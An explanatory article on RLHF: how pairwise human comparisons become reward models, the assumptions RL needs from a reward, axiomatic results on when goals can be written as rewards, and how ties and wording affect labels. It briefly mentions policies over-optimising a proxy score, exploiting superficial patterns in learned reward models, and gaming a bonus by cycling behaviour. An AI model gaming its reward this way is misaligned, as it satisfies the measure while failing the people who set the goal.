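# Preference functions, utility functions and the reward in reinforcement learning

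## What reinforcement learning needs from a reward, and what comparisons supply

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximize the total of a numerical signal called the reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same methods to tasks for which nobody can write down the reward. People pick the better of two outputs, a neural network learns to predict their choices, and the agent then trains on that network's output in place of a reward. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way in 2022, and developers of leading language models have used versions of the method since.

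Reinforcement learning theory starts from a reward, which is a number attached to a single event, but people supply comparisons between two events, with no number attached. Turning comparisons into something an optimiser can use requires assumptions, and it is useful to ask of each one whether anything goes wrong when it is false.

### The method on a small task

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) introduces the standard method with a thermostat that has to hold a room near 70°F. At each step the agent observes the temperature (the state), turns the heater on or off (the action), and receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. Transition probabilities describe how quickly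 the room warms or cools, which depends on physics the agent can't control. States, actions, transition probabilities and a fixed reward that depends only on the current step make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of a reinforcement learning task.

The agent aims to maximize the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Usually a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1.

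Shrink the room to two states, cold and comfortable, so that the arithmetic stays short. With the heater on, a comfortable room stays comfortable, and a cold room becomes comfortable at the next step with probability one half. With the heater off, the room is cold at the next step whatever it was before. A step that begins in comfort pays 1, a step that begins in the cold pays 0, and γ is 0.9. Write V(s) for the best expected return the agent can get starting from state s. The Bellman equation ties these values together:

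V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

In words, a state is worth the reward now plus the discounted average worth of wherever the agent lands next, given the best action. For the comfortable room with the heater on, V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10. For the cold room, V = 0 + 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × V), which gives about 8.2. Switching the heater off in a comfortable room would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 8.2, about 8.4, which is less than 10, so the best policy leaves it on. ("Value" here means expected return and nothing moral. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, complains that the RLHF literature uses the word in both senses without always keeping them apart.)

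Those few lines already assume five things about the reward.

Reinforcement learning needs the reward to be a single number. The toy thermostat's reward depends only on comfort, but a household also cares about the gas bill and the noise, so somebody has to combine all three into one number before training starts. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) quotes, is that this is always possible because every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal.

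The reward function r does not change during training. V appears on both sides of the equation, so the calculation is correct only if r is the same function throughout. If the occupants decide halfway through that they like 66°F, the 10 in the calculation is still based on the temperature they wanted before.

Reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of a maze with a reward of −1 per step, which encourages the shortest path because the penalty for twenty steps is twenty times the penalty for one. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) defines one policy as at least as good as another when its expected cumulative reward over n steps is at least as large for every n beyond some point. Only these totals matter, so it makes no difference whether the comfortable hours came together or were scattered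 through the night.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward whose averages are meaningful. Suppose everyone ranks a state called chilly between cold and comfortable. One action leads to chilly for certain, and another leads to cold or comfortable with equal probability. If cold is worth 0 and comfortable is worth 1, the gamble averages 0.5, so the certain outcome is better when chilly is worth 0.6 and the gamble is better when chilly is worth 0.4. Both values fit the same ranking. A ranking is therefore not enough for the Bellman equation, which also depends on how far apart the values are.

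The objective is to maximize reward, so more reward is always better. This does no harm for the thermostat, because its reward never exceeds 1 per step and a reward of 1 means that the room is at the right temperature.

### What one pair of answers contains

Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, compares two responses to a question about the capital of France. Response A is the single word "Paris". Response B also names Paris, and adds a date and the Eiffel Tower. The annotator prefers B.

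That judgement is one entry in a preference relation, which records whether one option ranks at least as high as another but assigns no numbers. It doesn't show how much better B is, or whether either response is any good. Some interfaces ask how much better one response is (Lambert mentions an eight-point scale for early versions of Anthropic's model Claude), but almost every team reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training on it.

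A preference function, P(y ≻ y′ | x), takes a prompt x and two responses and gives the probability that response y beats y′. If seventy out of a hundred people pick response B over response A, the probability that B beats A is 0.7. A network that learns such a function is called a pairwise preference model. Each probability applies to a pair of responses rather than to a single response. A thousand responses to the same prompt yield 499,500 pairs, each with its own probability, and the definition doesn't require those probabilities to be consistent with one another.

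A utility function assigns a number to each option so that ranking gambles by their expected utility matches the person's preferences. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives the conditions under which such a function exists. To find the utility of A, one needs a third response, such as the wrong answer "Lyon", and must ask whether the person would rather have A for certain or a lottery that gives B with probability 0.9 and "Lyon" with probability 0.1. If the person is indifferent, A has a utility of 0.9 on a scale where "Lyon" is 0 and B is 1. Those two endpoints are arbitrary because a utility function is fixed only up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, but once they are set, the person's preferences determine the value 0.9. It therefore makes sense to average utilities, as the Bellman equation does. Ordinary comparison data do not include lottery questions.

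Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which reads the prompt and one response and outputs a score. They usually train it under the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that P(y ≻ y′ | x) is the logistic function of the difference between the two responses' scores. A 70 per cent vote for B corresponds to a gap of about 0.85, so scores of 1 and 1.85 fit the vote as well as 101 and 101.85 do. A post on Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, calls such models "entirely relative" for this reason.

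Like a utility, the learned score gives each response one number, higher for the better one, but the size of the gap between two scores comes from how lopsided the vote was. Suppose 99 people in 100 prefer a response without a spelling slip to the same response with it. The gap is then about 4.6, more than five times the gap between A and B, even though the slip may matter very little to any of the 99. A question that matters enormously can split people 70 to 30, which produces a much smaller gap. Averaging the scores can therefore be a mistake even when they predict every vote correctly.

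### The usual pipeline

Developers start with a language model already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They collect comparisons between pairs of its responses, fit a reward model to those comparisons, and train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce responses that score well. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established this procedure, used about 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, according to Lambert's textbook.

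The reward model is normally a language model with its last part replaced. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) puts a linear layer on top of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, so that it outputs one number, and trains it for a single pass over human preference pairs. The paper treats this number as a "proxy metric" for quality.

The last step maximises this objective over policies π:

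E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

The prompt x comes from a dataset, the response y comes from the policy, and r is the learned score. The reference policy π_ref is the model from which this training starts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probability distribution differs from the reference policy's. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the policy gives a response and the probability the reference policy gives it. It is zero when the two distributions agree. The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty is included because the score is a stand-in for quality, and optimising the score too strongly can raise it while quality falls (over-optimisation).

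The standard set-up, as the textbook describes it, lacks much of what the thermostat example had. A whole response counts as one action, the response does not determine the next prompt, and there is no discounting. Each episode lasts one step, a problem called a bandit. There are no future rewards for the Bellman equation to include, and the assumption that reward adds up over time hardly matters, at least until the model holds long conversations or works as an agent over many steps.

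The assumption about averages still matters, however, because the objective is an expected score over responses and prompts. A prompt whose responses have widely spread scores affects the total more than one whose scores are close together. Some training algorithms reduce this effect. *GLM-5* (2026) uses GRPO, which takes several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. This removes the arbitrary zero and unit for each prompt but keeps the relative spacing of the responses, which came from the votes.

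### Where comparisons are still in use

By 2026 comparisons supply only part of the reward in post-training, the stages that follow a language model's initial training on text. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a training set of 2,847 competition programming problems. The system compiles and runs the model's solution, then gives a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. This reward fits the assumptions of reinforcement learning well because it is a single number, does not change over time, and has an average equal to the share of problems solved.

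Developers often drop the KL penalty in this setting. *GLM-5* removes it from the reasoning stage to speed up improvement, and Lambert's textbook lists its removal as a common practice in training reasoning models, where runs are longer and the reward is less prone to over-optimisation. Whether developers use the penalty therefore depends partly on how far they trust the reward.

Nobody can write a program that checks tone or decides which of two poems about an optimistic goldfish is better (Lambert's example), so developers still rely on somebody's judgement for such tasks. In the main reinforcement learning stage of *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, each sample goes to either a verifier or a reward model, depending on the task. NVIDIA also trained a separate "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF, for chat and human preferences. The final Super model then learned to imitate it on 20 per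 cent of the prompts in one stage of distillation and 30 per cent in the next. For general conversation, *GLM-5* describes a mixture of fixed rules, learned reward models, and language models that act as judges. Its developers found the learned reward models efficient and low in variance, but easier to exploit through superficial patterns. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) summarises another variant, which breaks quality into explicit written criteria, has a language model judge each one, and combines the verdicts into a single number. It is hard to know how much of this holds for the leading closed models, since their developers have not published full training details.

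The form of the reward model is changing too. The reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reads two responses together, writes out the strengths and weaknesses of both, and outputs a helpfulness score for each and a ranking. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) runs a model of this type on every pair of responses sampled for a prompt and aggregates the results. For the alignment teacher, NVIDIA compared every response with one fixed response from another open model, Gemma 4 31B-it.

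This is partly a return to the preference function. But fixing one of the two responses in a comparison, or averaging over all the opposing responses, leaves a function of a single response. The optimiser still receives one number per response and maximises its average. The pairwise comparison now happens inside the reward model, but the assumptions about the number it outputs are unchanged.

### Costs, rewards and preferences

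Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) argue in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that costs, rewards and preferences differ in kind, not just in form, and that RLHF treats them as the same thing because all three can be presented as a number to optimise.

Costs come from control engineering, where an engineer writes down an expression for something physical, such as the energy a machine uses over an episode, and a controller's success is clearly defined. The word "reward" comes from psychological studies of how animals repeat actions that bring good results. In reinforcement learning it came to mean a signal that the environment returns, such as points in a game. Multiplying a cost by minus one turns it into a reward, as the Interconnects post points out. Both are functions, so the same action in the same state gives the same number.

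Preferences lack that property. How an interface displays the options affects which one people choose. Someone who labels hundreds of pairs in a row may judge the last by a different standard from the first, but training treats the labels as independent. People also disagree with each other, and reward models combine their conflicting judgments into one score. Lambert and colleagues cite agreement rates of roughly 60 to 75 per cent between humans and reward models.

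The Bellman equation and the methods built on it were developed for closed environments whose behaviour does not change, with a reward that could be written as a formula. The proofs that these methods find good policies depend on those conditions. RLHF uses the same methods, but as Lambert says in *Lecture 8*, "we inherit RL's optimizers without inheriting its guarantees". Lambert and colleagues list what RLHF took on with these methods, separating "assumptions", which are explicit premises with a theoretical literature behind them, from "presumptions", which are habits of practice. The assumptions include the ideas that every preference can be quantified and that a higher reward means better behaviour. One presumption is that pairwise choices are a suitable basis for human values.

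The claim about guarantees is weaker than it sounds. A frozen reward model always gives the same score to the same prompt and response, and one-step episodes require no long-term planning. Whatever theorists can prove about maximising a fixed reward in a bandit problem therefore applies to maximising the learned score. Deep reinforcement learning also had few guarantees to begin with, and Lambert and colleagues themselves say that nobody has documented well how its methods succeed. A neural network that plays Atari games has no proof of optimality, although nobody disputes what its game score means.

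Comparisons still differ in kind from a reward, and the gap lies between the comparisons and the score derived from them. No theorem about the optimiser can show that the highest-scoring response is the one people wanted.

### The reply that it works

Defenders of the pipeline can point to its results, and Lambert, who helped to write the critique, does so in his textbook. He credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT. He writes that in 2023 many companies doubted they needed the method, and "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a common phrase, but the companies that embraced RLHF early came out ahead. He also reports that RLHF generalises across domains far better than instruction tuning does.

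One of its examples shows how large the change is. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the untuned model Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush and then continues with text about governors, gambling law and calendar conventions. Tülu 3 405B, which has had full post-training, answers in two sentences. The difference reflects all of that post-training, and RLHF is only one part of it.

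A useful model is some evidence about the assumptions, but it has several possible explanations. The assumptions might hold well enough. They might fail harmlessly because the KL penalty keeps the policy among responses that the reward model scores accurately. Or developers might be catching the damage by hand, choosing among checkpoints and retraining when a model turns out badly. The evidence is also somewhat circular. Lambert and colleagues observe that the field considers a reward model good when it is good for the downstream task. A useful product is therefore taken as evidence that the score is good, without anyone having examined the score.

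The reply can be tested on each of the five assumptions separately. If the reply is right, then where real comparisons violate an assumption, people will like a policy trained with that assumption at least as much as one trained by a method that doesn't make it.

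## Deciding whether a goal can be written as a reward

Annotators make mistakes and disagree, but even a developer who knew somebody's preferences perfectly might not be able to express them as a reward. Sutton's reward hypothesis, which he stated informally, is that a reward can always express them. Since 2019, several papers have formalized the hypothesis and proved theorems that identify the goals for which it fails.

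### The four axioms

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem that the later work relies on. It places four conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. A room that can be cold, chilly or comfortable can illustrate all four axioms.

Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if the person ranks a comfortable room at least as high as a chilly one, and a chilly room at least as high as a cold one, they also rank a comfortable room at least as high as a cold one. Continuity means that, for some probability p, the person is indifferent between a chilly room for certain and a lottery that gives a comfortable room with probability p and a cold one otherwise.

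Independence means that adding the same risk to two options does not change which is better. Someone who prefers a comfortable room to a chilly one must also prefer "heads comfortable, tails the boiler breaks" to "heads chilly, tails the boiler breaks". Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend this by imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. The choice makes no difference if the coin shows tails, and if it shows heads, the choice is between comfortable and chilly, which the person has already settled.

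A person's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all lotteries as the person does. The proof gives the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, as in the "Paris" example. The utility of chilly is then the probability p from the continuity axiom. By independence, we can replace each outcome in a lottery with the equivalent gamble between the best and worst outcomes. This reduces every lottery to a single probability of getting the best outcome, which equals the lottery's expected utility.

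Lotteries also give differences in utility a meaning, which a plain ranking cannot do. Suppose A is better than B by as much as C is better than D:

u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D)

Moving terms across and halving gives

½u(A) + ½u(D) = ½u(B) + ½u(C)

Each side is now the expected utility of a coin flip, so the statement about amounts has become a statement about preference. The person is indifferent between a fair coin flip for A or D and a fair coin flip for B or C. Statements about ratios can be converted in the same way with a biased coin. If A beats B by α times as much as C beats D, the person is indifferent between a lottery that gives A with probability 1/(1+α) and D otherwise, and one that gives B with probability 1/(1+α) and C otherwise.

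### A reward that remembers everything

In reinforcement learning, the outcome is a history, a sequence of observations and actions. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Michael Bowling and colleagues start from a person's preferences over lotteries of finite histories. They count one policy as better than another if the person prefers the histories it produces at every length from some point onwards.

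If those preferences obey the four axioms, every history h has a utility u(h), and a reward follows at once. Pay the agent, for each step t, the change in utility that the step brings:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history h with t added at the end. When the rewards are summed over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the final history minus that of the empty history. Maximising the total reward is therefore the same as maximising utility. On this reading, the four axioms are enough for the reward hypothesis to hold.

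The drawback is that the reward for a step depends on everything before it. A thermostat trained this way might need a record of every temperature since its installation to calculate the reward for one warm hour. The number of possible histories also grows exponentially with their length, so an agent rarely sees the same one twice and has little to learn from. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives this as one reason for studying only Markov rewards, which depend on the current step and not on earlier ones.

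Including the history in the state is easier for a language model than for a thermostat. A language model generates each new word from the prompt and its own text so far, so its state already contains the history, and a reward model scores the whole response. The one-step version of RLHF has no reward to divide between steps, so preferences that satisfy the four axioms can be written as a reward. Including the history becomes difficult again when a model works as an agent and its record is too long to process at every step.

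### The fifth axiom

For a Markov reward to exist, the preferences must obey one more condition, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* calls temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires the gap between "t then A" and "t then B" to be γ(t) times the gap between A and B, where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. Written with a biased coin, so that it mentions only preferences, it is

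1/(1+γ(t)) · (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) · B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) · (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) · A

where ~ means indifference. When γ(t) is 1 the coin is fair. Suppose A is a wedding, B is a dentist's appointment and t is an hour in a waiting room. One lottery gives an even chance of the wedding after the wait or the dentist without it. The other puts the wait before the dentist instead. The axiom requires the person not to care which, however much they prefer the wedding.

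To get a reward out of this, let B be the empty history and set its utility to 0. Taking expected utilities on both sides and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) leaves u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h). Call u(t), the utility of a history containing only that step, the reward r(t):

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences obey the five axioms if and only if there are functions r and γ such that a history is worth the reward r for its first step plus the worth of the rest, discounted by γ. This has the same form as the Bellman equation. There is also a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean.

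The theorem determines r up to a positive scale factor. An ordinary utility function also has an arbitrary zero, but setting the utility of the empty history to 0 removes that choice. Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy. In the maze with a reward of −1 per step, adding 2 to every reward makes each step earn +1, so the agent does best by never leaving. In a one-step problem, the same addition would not affect which action is best, because every episode has the same length.

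A reward that only has to pick out the best policy can take more forms than one that has to rank every history. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, for motivation, also aims to beat yesterday's time each day. If the runner gets a bonus for each faster day and no penalty for slower ones, they can collect the bonus forever by repeatedly slowing down and speeding up again. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to avoid this by making the bonus the change in a quantity that depends on the state, so that a setback loses as much reward as the recovery gains.

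*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also gives a procedure for finding the reward. It needs only the utility of each step taken once and twice in a row, since the recursion gives γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. This takes few questions, but all of them are about lotteries, which ordinary RLHF comparisons don't include.

### Consistent spelling

Abel and colleagues start from behaviour instead of outcomes. A designer has a task in mind, such as a set of acceptable policies, and can communicate it to the agent only through a reward. The policies are deterministic, meaning each picks one action in each state. A reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy has a higher expected return from the starting state than every unacceptable one.

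Suppose a program writes a headline, then a caption, then a headline, and so on, choosing British or American spelling each time. The editor accepts either spelling as long as headlines and captions match. There are two states, headline and caption, and the choice of spelling doesn't affect which comes next. Of the four policies, British for both (BB) and American for both (AA) are acceptable, while BA and AB are not.

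With a discount of 0.9 and a headline first, the discounted number of headlines is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, about 5.26, and the discounted number of captions is about 4.74. Let h_B and h_A be the rewards for a British and an American headline, and c_B and c_A the rewards for captions. The expected returns are

V(BB) = 5.26 h_B + 4.74 c_B

V(AA) = 5.26 h_A + 4.74 c_A

V(BA) = 5.26 h_B + 4.74 c_A

V(AB) = 5.26 h_A + 4.74 c_B

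The sum of the first two lines contains the same four terms as the sum of the last two, so V(BB) + V(AA) = V(BA) + V(AB). For both acceptable policies to have higher values than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would have to be larger, which no choice of the four rewards can achieve.

Abel and colleagues use the opposite goal, in which the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. They show that this goal cannot be written as a reward, whatever the discount or the rule for how one state leads to the next.

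The same sum explains a milder failure. Suppose the editor accepts any policy except AA, which uses American spelling throughout. Rewarding British spelling in both states ranks AA below the other three. But if the editor also wants those three to be equally good, the sum makes AA exactly as good as they are.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) states the general condition for a set of policies to be the optimal ones under some Markov reward. It must be possible to list the permitted actions for each state separately, so that a policy is optimal exactly when it always chooses from the lists. A requirement that two states agree cannot take that form. Nor can a requirement to be unpredictable: no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would do just as well. (The KL penalty in RLHF can make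 a mixture of responses strictly best, but it depends on the policy's probabilities, so it is not a Markov reward.)

To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. They could test each set efficiently because an expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The tasks people want done are not random, though, so these shares are weak evidence of how often a developer would meet the problem.

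The repair is often simple. If the state also records the spelling of the last item, a reward of 1 for each match expresses the editor's goal. The original set-up fails the fifth axiom because the editor's ranking of two captions reverses depending on the spelling in the headline before them. Including that spelling in the state fixes this. A language model with the article in its input already has this information.

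How much the counterexample weakens the reward hypothesis depends on what counts as a goal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that if the goal is one particular deterministic policy, a suitable reward always exists, such as +1 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. But to write that reward, the designer must know the right action in every state before training starts, which for chess would mean having already solved the game. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* similarly objects that defining goals by behaviour leaves the agent little to work out. That is a good reason to start from preferences over outcomes, which can be clear even when nobody knows how to achieve the best outcome.

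### How much a step may change what follows

Reinforcement learning usually discounts future rewards by the same factor γ at every step. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, shows that reasonable preferences can rule out a constant γ. In the paper's example, a walker follows one of three parallel paths along a cliff and can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the low path forever is worth 100, on the high path 50, and on the middle path 0. From the middle path, jumping down at once is worth 80, and waiting one step first is worth 70. From the high path, jumping down twice in a row is worth 70, and waiting one step first is worth 60.

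If a fixed γ could represent the walker's preferences, a step along the middle path would have to earn 70 − 80γ and a step along the high path 60 − 70γ. The first is larger by 10 − 10γ, which is positive for any γ below 1. Staying on the middle path forever would therefore be worth more than staying on the high path forever, but the walker prefers the high path. With γ = 0.9, the middle and high paths are worth −20 and −30 instead of 0 and 50.

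The conflict disappears if the discount can depend on the step. All the numbers are consistent if a step on the high path gives a reward of 25 and multiplies the value of what follows by 0.5, while a step on the middle path gives a reward of 0 and multiplies that value by 0.875.

Pitis proves that for any fixed γ below 1, exactly one reward function has optimal values that match the true utilities, so the wrong discount does no harm if the agent finds the best policy. But that reward can rank suboptimal policies in the wrong order. Agents usually end up with a suboptimal policy on complicated tasks, so an agent that increases its return may be moving to a policy its designer likes less.

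The three axiomatic accounts differ in what they rank and in how strictly they limit the effect of one step on the worth of later steps.

| Account | What people rank | Added to the four axioms | Worth of a sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | A starting state together with a policy | Policies with identical results are equally good; plans stay consistent; the far future fades | Reward plus a multiple of the future, which may exceed 1 at some steps |
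| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Lotteries over finite trajectories | Memorylessness | Reward plus any positive multiple of the future |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | The same | Additivity | Plain sum of rewards |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | The same | Path-obliviousness | Value of the last state minus value of the first |
| *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* | Lotteries over finite histories | Temporal γ-indifference | Reward plus a multiple of the future between 0 and 1 |

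Memorylessness means that the past can be ignored when comparing futures that start from the same state. Additivity is stronger and allows each part of a trajectory to be improved separately. Path-obliviousness is stronger still and means that only the starting and final states count. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess and freestyle swimming as examples of tasks where only the result matters, and gymnastics and diving as tasks where how it is reached also matters.

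Pitis ranks policies instead of trajectories to avoid an ambiguity. Someone who watches a walker pass close to the edge without falling could judge either what happened or what could have happened, and two people may reasonably choose differently. Developers can at least show people a trajectory, but there is no obvious way to ask them to rank policies, as Pitis concedes.

### Goals that break the axioms

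Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, advise designers to learn what they give up when they write a goal as a reward. One of their examples is completeness, the requirement that any two options can be compared. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses whether values such as justice and happiness can be compared, and add a more ordinary pair, a walk on the beach and breakfast.

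Being unable to compare two things is different from being indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between the walk and the breakfast would choose the walk if it came with a free coffee, but someone who cannot compare them may still be unable to choose. A reward function cannot represent this inability, because it gives each option a number, so either one is higher or they are equal. When a person cannot compare the options, the designer supplies a ranking or, if the score is learned, the network extrapolates one from other comparisons.

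The usual reply is correct that the agent has to do something and that whatever it does will look like a ranking. But this shows only that the agent needs a rule for acting, and the rule could be to ask the person. Chang's remark that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass, suggests another partial remedy. Annotators who cannot say which of two answers is better may still be able to say which is more accurate. Somebody would then have to decide how to weigh accuracy against kindness, so this may only move the difficulty to that decision.

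Transitivity is easier to defend as a condition on goals. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original item and less money. (Recorded judgements do sometimes contain cycles, but that is a separate question from what a sensible goal looks like.)

Independence is harder to judge, partly because "risk aversion" covers several different things. A person who prefers £40 for certain to an even chance of £100 or nothing breaks no axiom, because £100 may have less than twice the utility of £40 if nothing has a utility of 0. The economist Maurice Allais described a pattern that does violate independence. Many people prefer a certain million to a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million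 to an 11 per cent chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of a million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11 per cent chance too. No utility function, and therefore no reward, fits both of these preferences.

Some attempts to make an agent cautious strengthen the case for independence. Suppose an agent maximises its average return minus three times the variance. It prefers a sure 1.2 to a sure 1. Now suppose it receives its chosen prize only if a coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise. The larger prize scores 0.6 − 3 × 0.36 = −0.48 and the smaller 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25, so the agent chooses the smaller prize even though the odds are the same. Few designers would want that, and the variance penalty seems to be at fault.

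A limit on average resource use is a more reasonable exception. Say a taxi firm wants as many fares as possible while its average energy use stays at or below 10 units a day. Plan A brings 10 fares for 10 units. Plan B brings 12 fares for 11 units, which is over the limit, so the firm prefers A. If a coin flip keeps the taxi in the garage half the time, using no energy, both plans fall within the limit and the firm prefers B. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* uses a similar case to show that such goals can violate independence and continuity. Developers can subtract a penalty for each unit of energy from the reward, but the paper cites an argument by Csaba Szepesvári that this does not work in general.

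Continuity also fails for anyone who puts safety absolutely first. Such a person would not accept any increase in the chance of a crash, however small, in return for any number of punctual arrivals. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that if preferences satisfy the other three axioms and memorylessness but not continuity, the reward becomes a list of numbers. The agent compares these lists the way a dictionary orders words, so the second number matters only when the first numbers are equal. A taxi with such a goal would stay in the garage if that were even slightly safer than driving. People who describe safety as an absolute priority still take taxis, so many of them probably would trade some safety for other things, but only at a very steep rate, which a single number can represent.

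The general defence of the axioms is that they describe coherent goals, not human choices. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* uses this defence to answer experiments in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people often depart from the von Neumann–Morgenstern model. A person can have a coherent goal and pursue it badly, and someone who sees the Allais choices side by side may want to change one of them. The defence works well for a designer who thinks a reward over before writing it. It works less well for RLHF, where the evidence about the goal is people's choices, including choices they would change on reflection.

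### Rewards among other ways to state a goal

Abel and Ho compare a reward function to an expression in a language. A reward of 7 gets its meaning only from a rule for combining rewards into a return and from the resulting ranking of policies, so two reward functions with quite different numbers can express the same goal. On this view, the theorems are about how many goals a given language can express, and Markov reward is one of several languages.

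They list eleven such languages and compare them on whether each can express more than a Markov reward can, and whether efficient methods based on the Bellman equation still work with it. Average reward, limits on spending, some forms of risk sensitivity and temporal logic satisfy both criteria. In temporal logic, a designer can write conditions such as "reach the exit and never touch the fire". The dictionary-style rewards can express more than a Markov reward, but the efficient methods don't work with them.

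Abel and Ho leave open which axioms a goal should satisfy. They also ask whether a designer should start with rewards, which are easy to compute with, or with preferences, which give rewards their meaning. RLHF starts with preferences, but only those that people reveal when they compare a limited number of responses.

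## Asking for comparisons: what an answer measures

To train a reward model on someone's preferences, a developer has to choose two things to show them, word a question, offer possible answers and store the reply. Each of these steps can lose or alter information.

### Clips, ties and discarded pairs

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised learning a reward from comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They could pick either clip, call them equally good, or say they couldn't compare the two. The average answer took three to five seconds, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

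The researchers stored a choice as (1, 0) or (0, 1). They stored a tie as (½, ½), which trained the reward network to predict even odds for that pair. They discarded the pairs that contractors couldn't compare, though only in those answers did contractors report a failure of completeness, the axiom that a person can rank any two options. The network was trained without those answers and still gave every clip a number.

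Christiano and colleagues assumed that the probability of a person choosing one clip over another is the logistic function of the difference between the clips' total rewards. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the sum of a clip's step rewards as its score. They added a 10 per cent chance of a random answer, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is far better. They also left out discounting, in effect assuming that people don't care when in the clip something good happens.

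### From an answer to a label

Preference datasets for language models usually don't record how much better one response is than the other. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a typical entry contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. A pair graded 9 and 8 therefore gets the same label as a pair graded 9 and 2.

This format also cannot record ties, although they are common. *TODO* (2024) reports ties in 29.4 per cent of a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' responses. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 graded the responses, 17.0 per cent of pairs have equal scores.

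Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out what happens when labellers have to choose anyway and pick at random. They use an extension of the Bradley–Terry model in which a parameter θ sets how often people see a tie:

P(y ≻ y′) = exp(r(y)) / [ exp(r(y)) + θ · exp(r(y′)) ]

With θ = 2, two equally good responses tie a third of the time. If one response is better by 1, people pick it 57.6 per cent of the time, pick the other 15.5 per cent, and call a tie in the remaining 26.9 per cent. Splitting the ties evenly gives the better response 71 per cent of the votes, and fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to those votes gives a gap of 0.90 instead of 1.

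Liu and colleagues call this bias substantial, and it grows with θ. But at θ = 2 it cannot exceed 0.22, so forcing labellers to choose seems fairly harmless when ties are about as common as in Chatbot Arena. The assumption that labellers settle ties at random matters more. If they choose the longer response instead, the network learns to reward length.

### What wording and display change

The same person can also give different answers to the same question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares labels to survey answers. Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions they have no opinion about, and that they often make up a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

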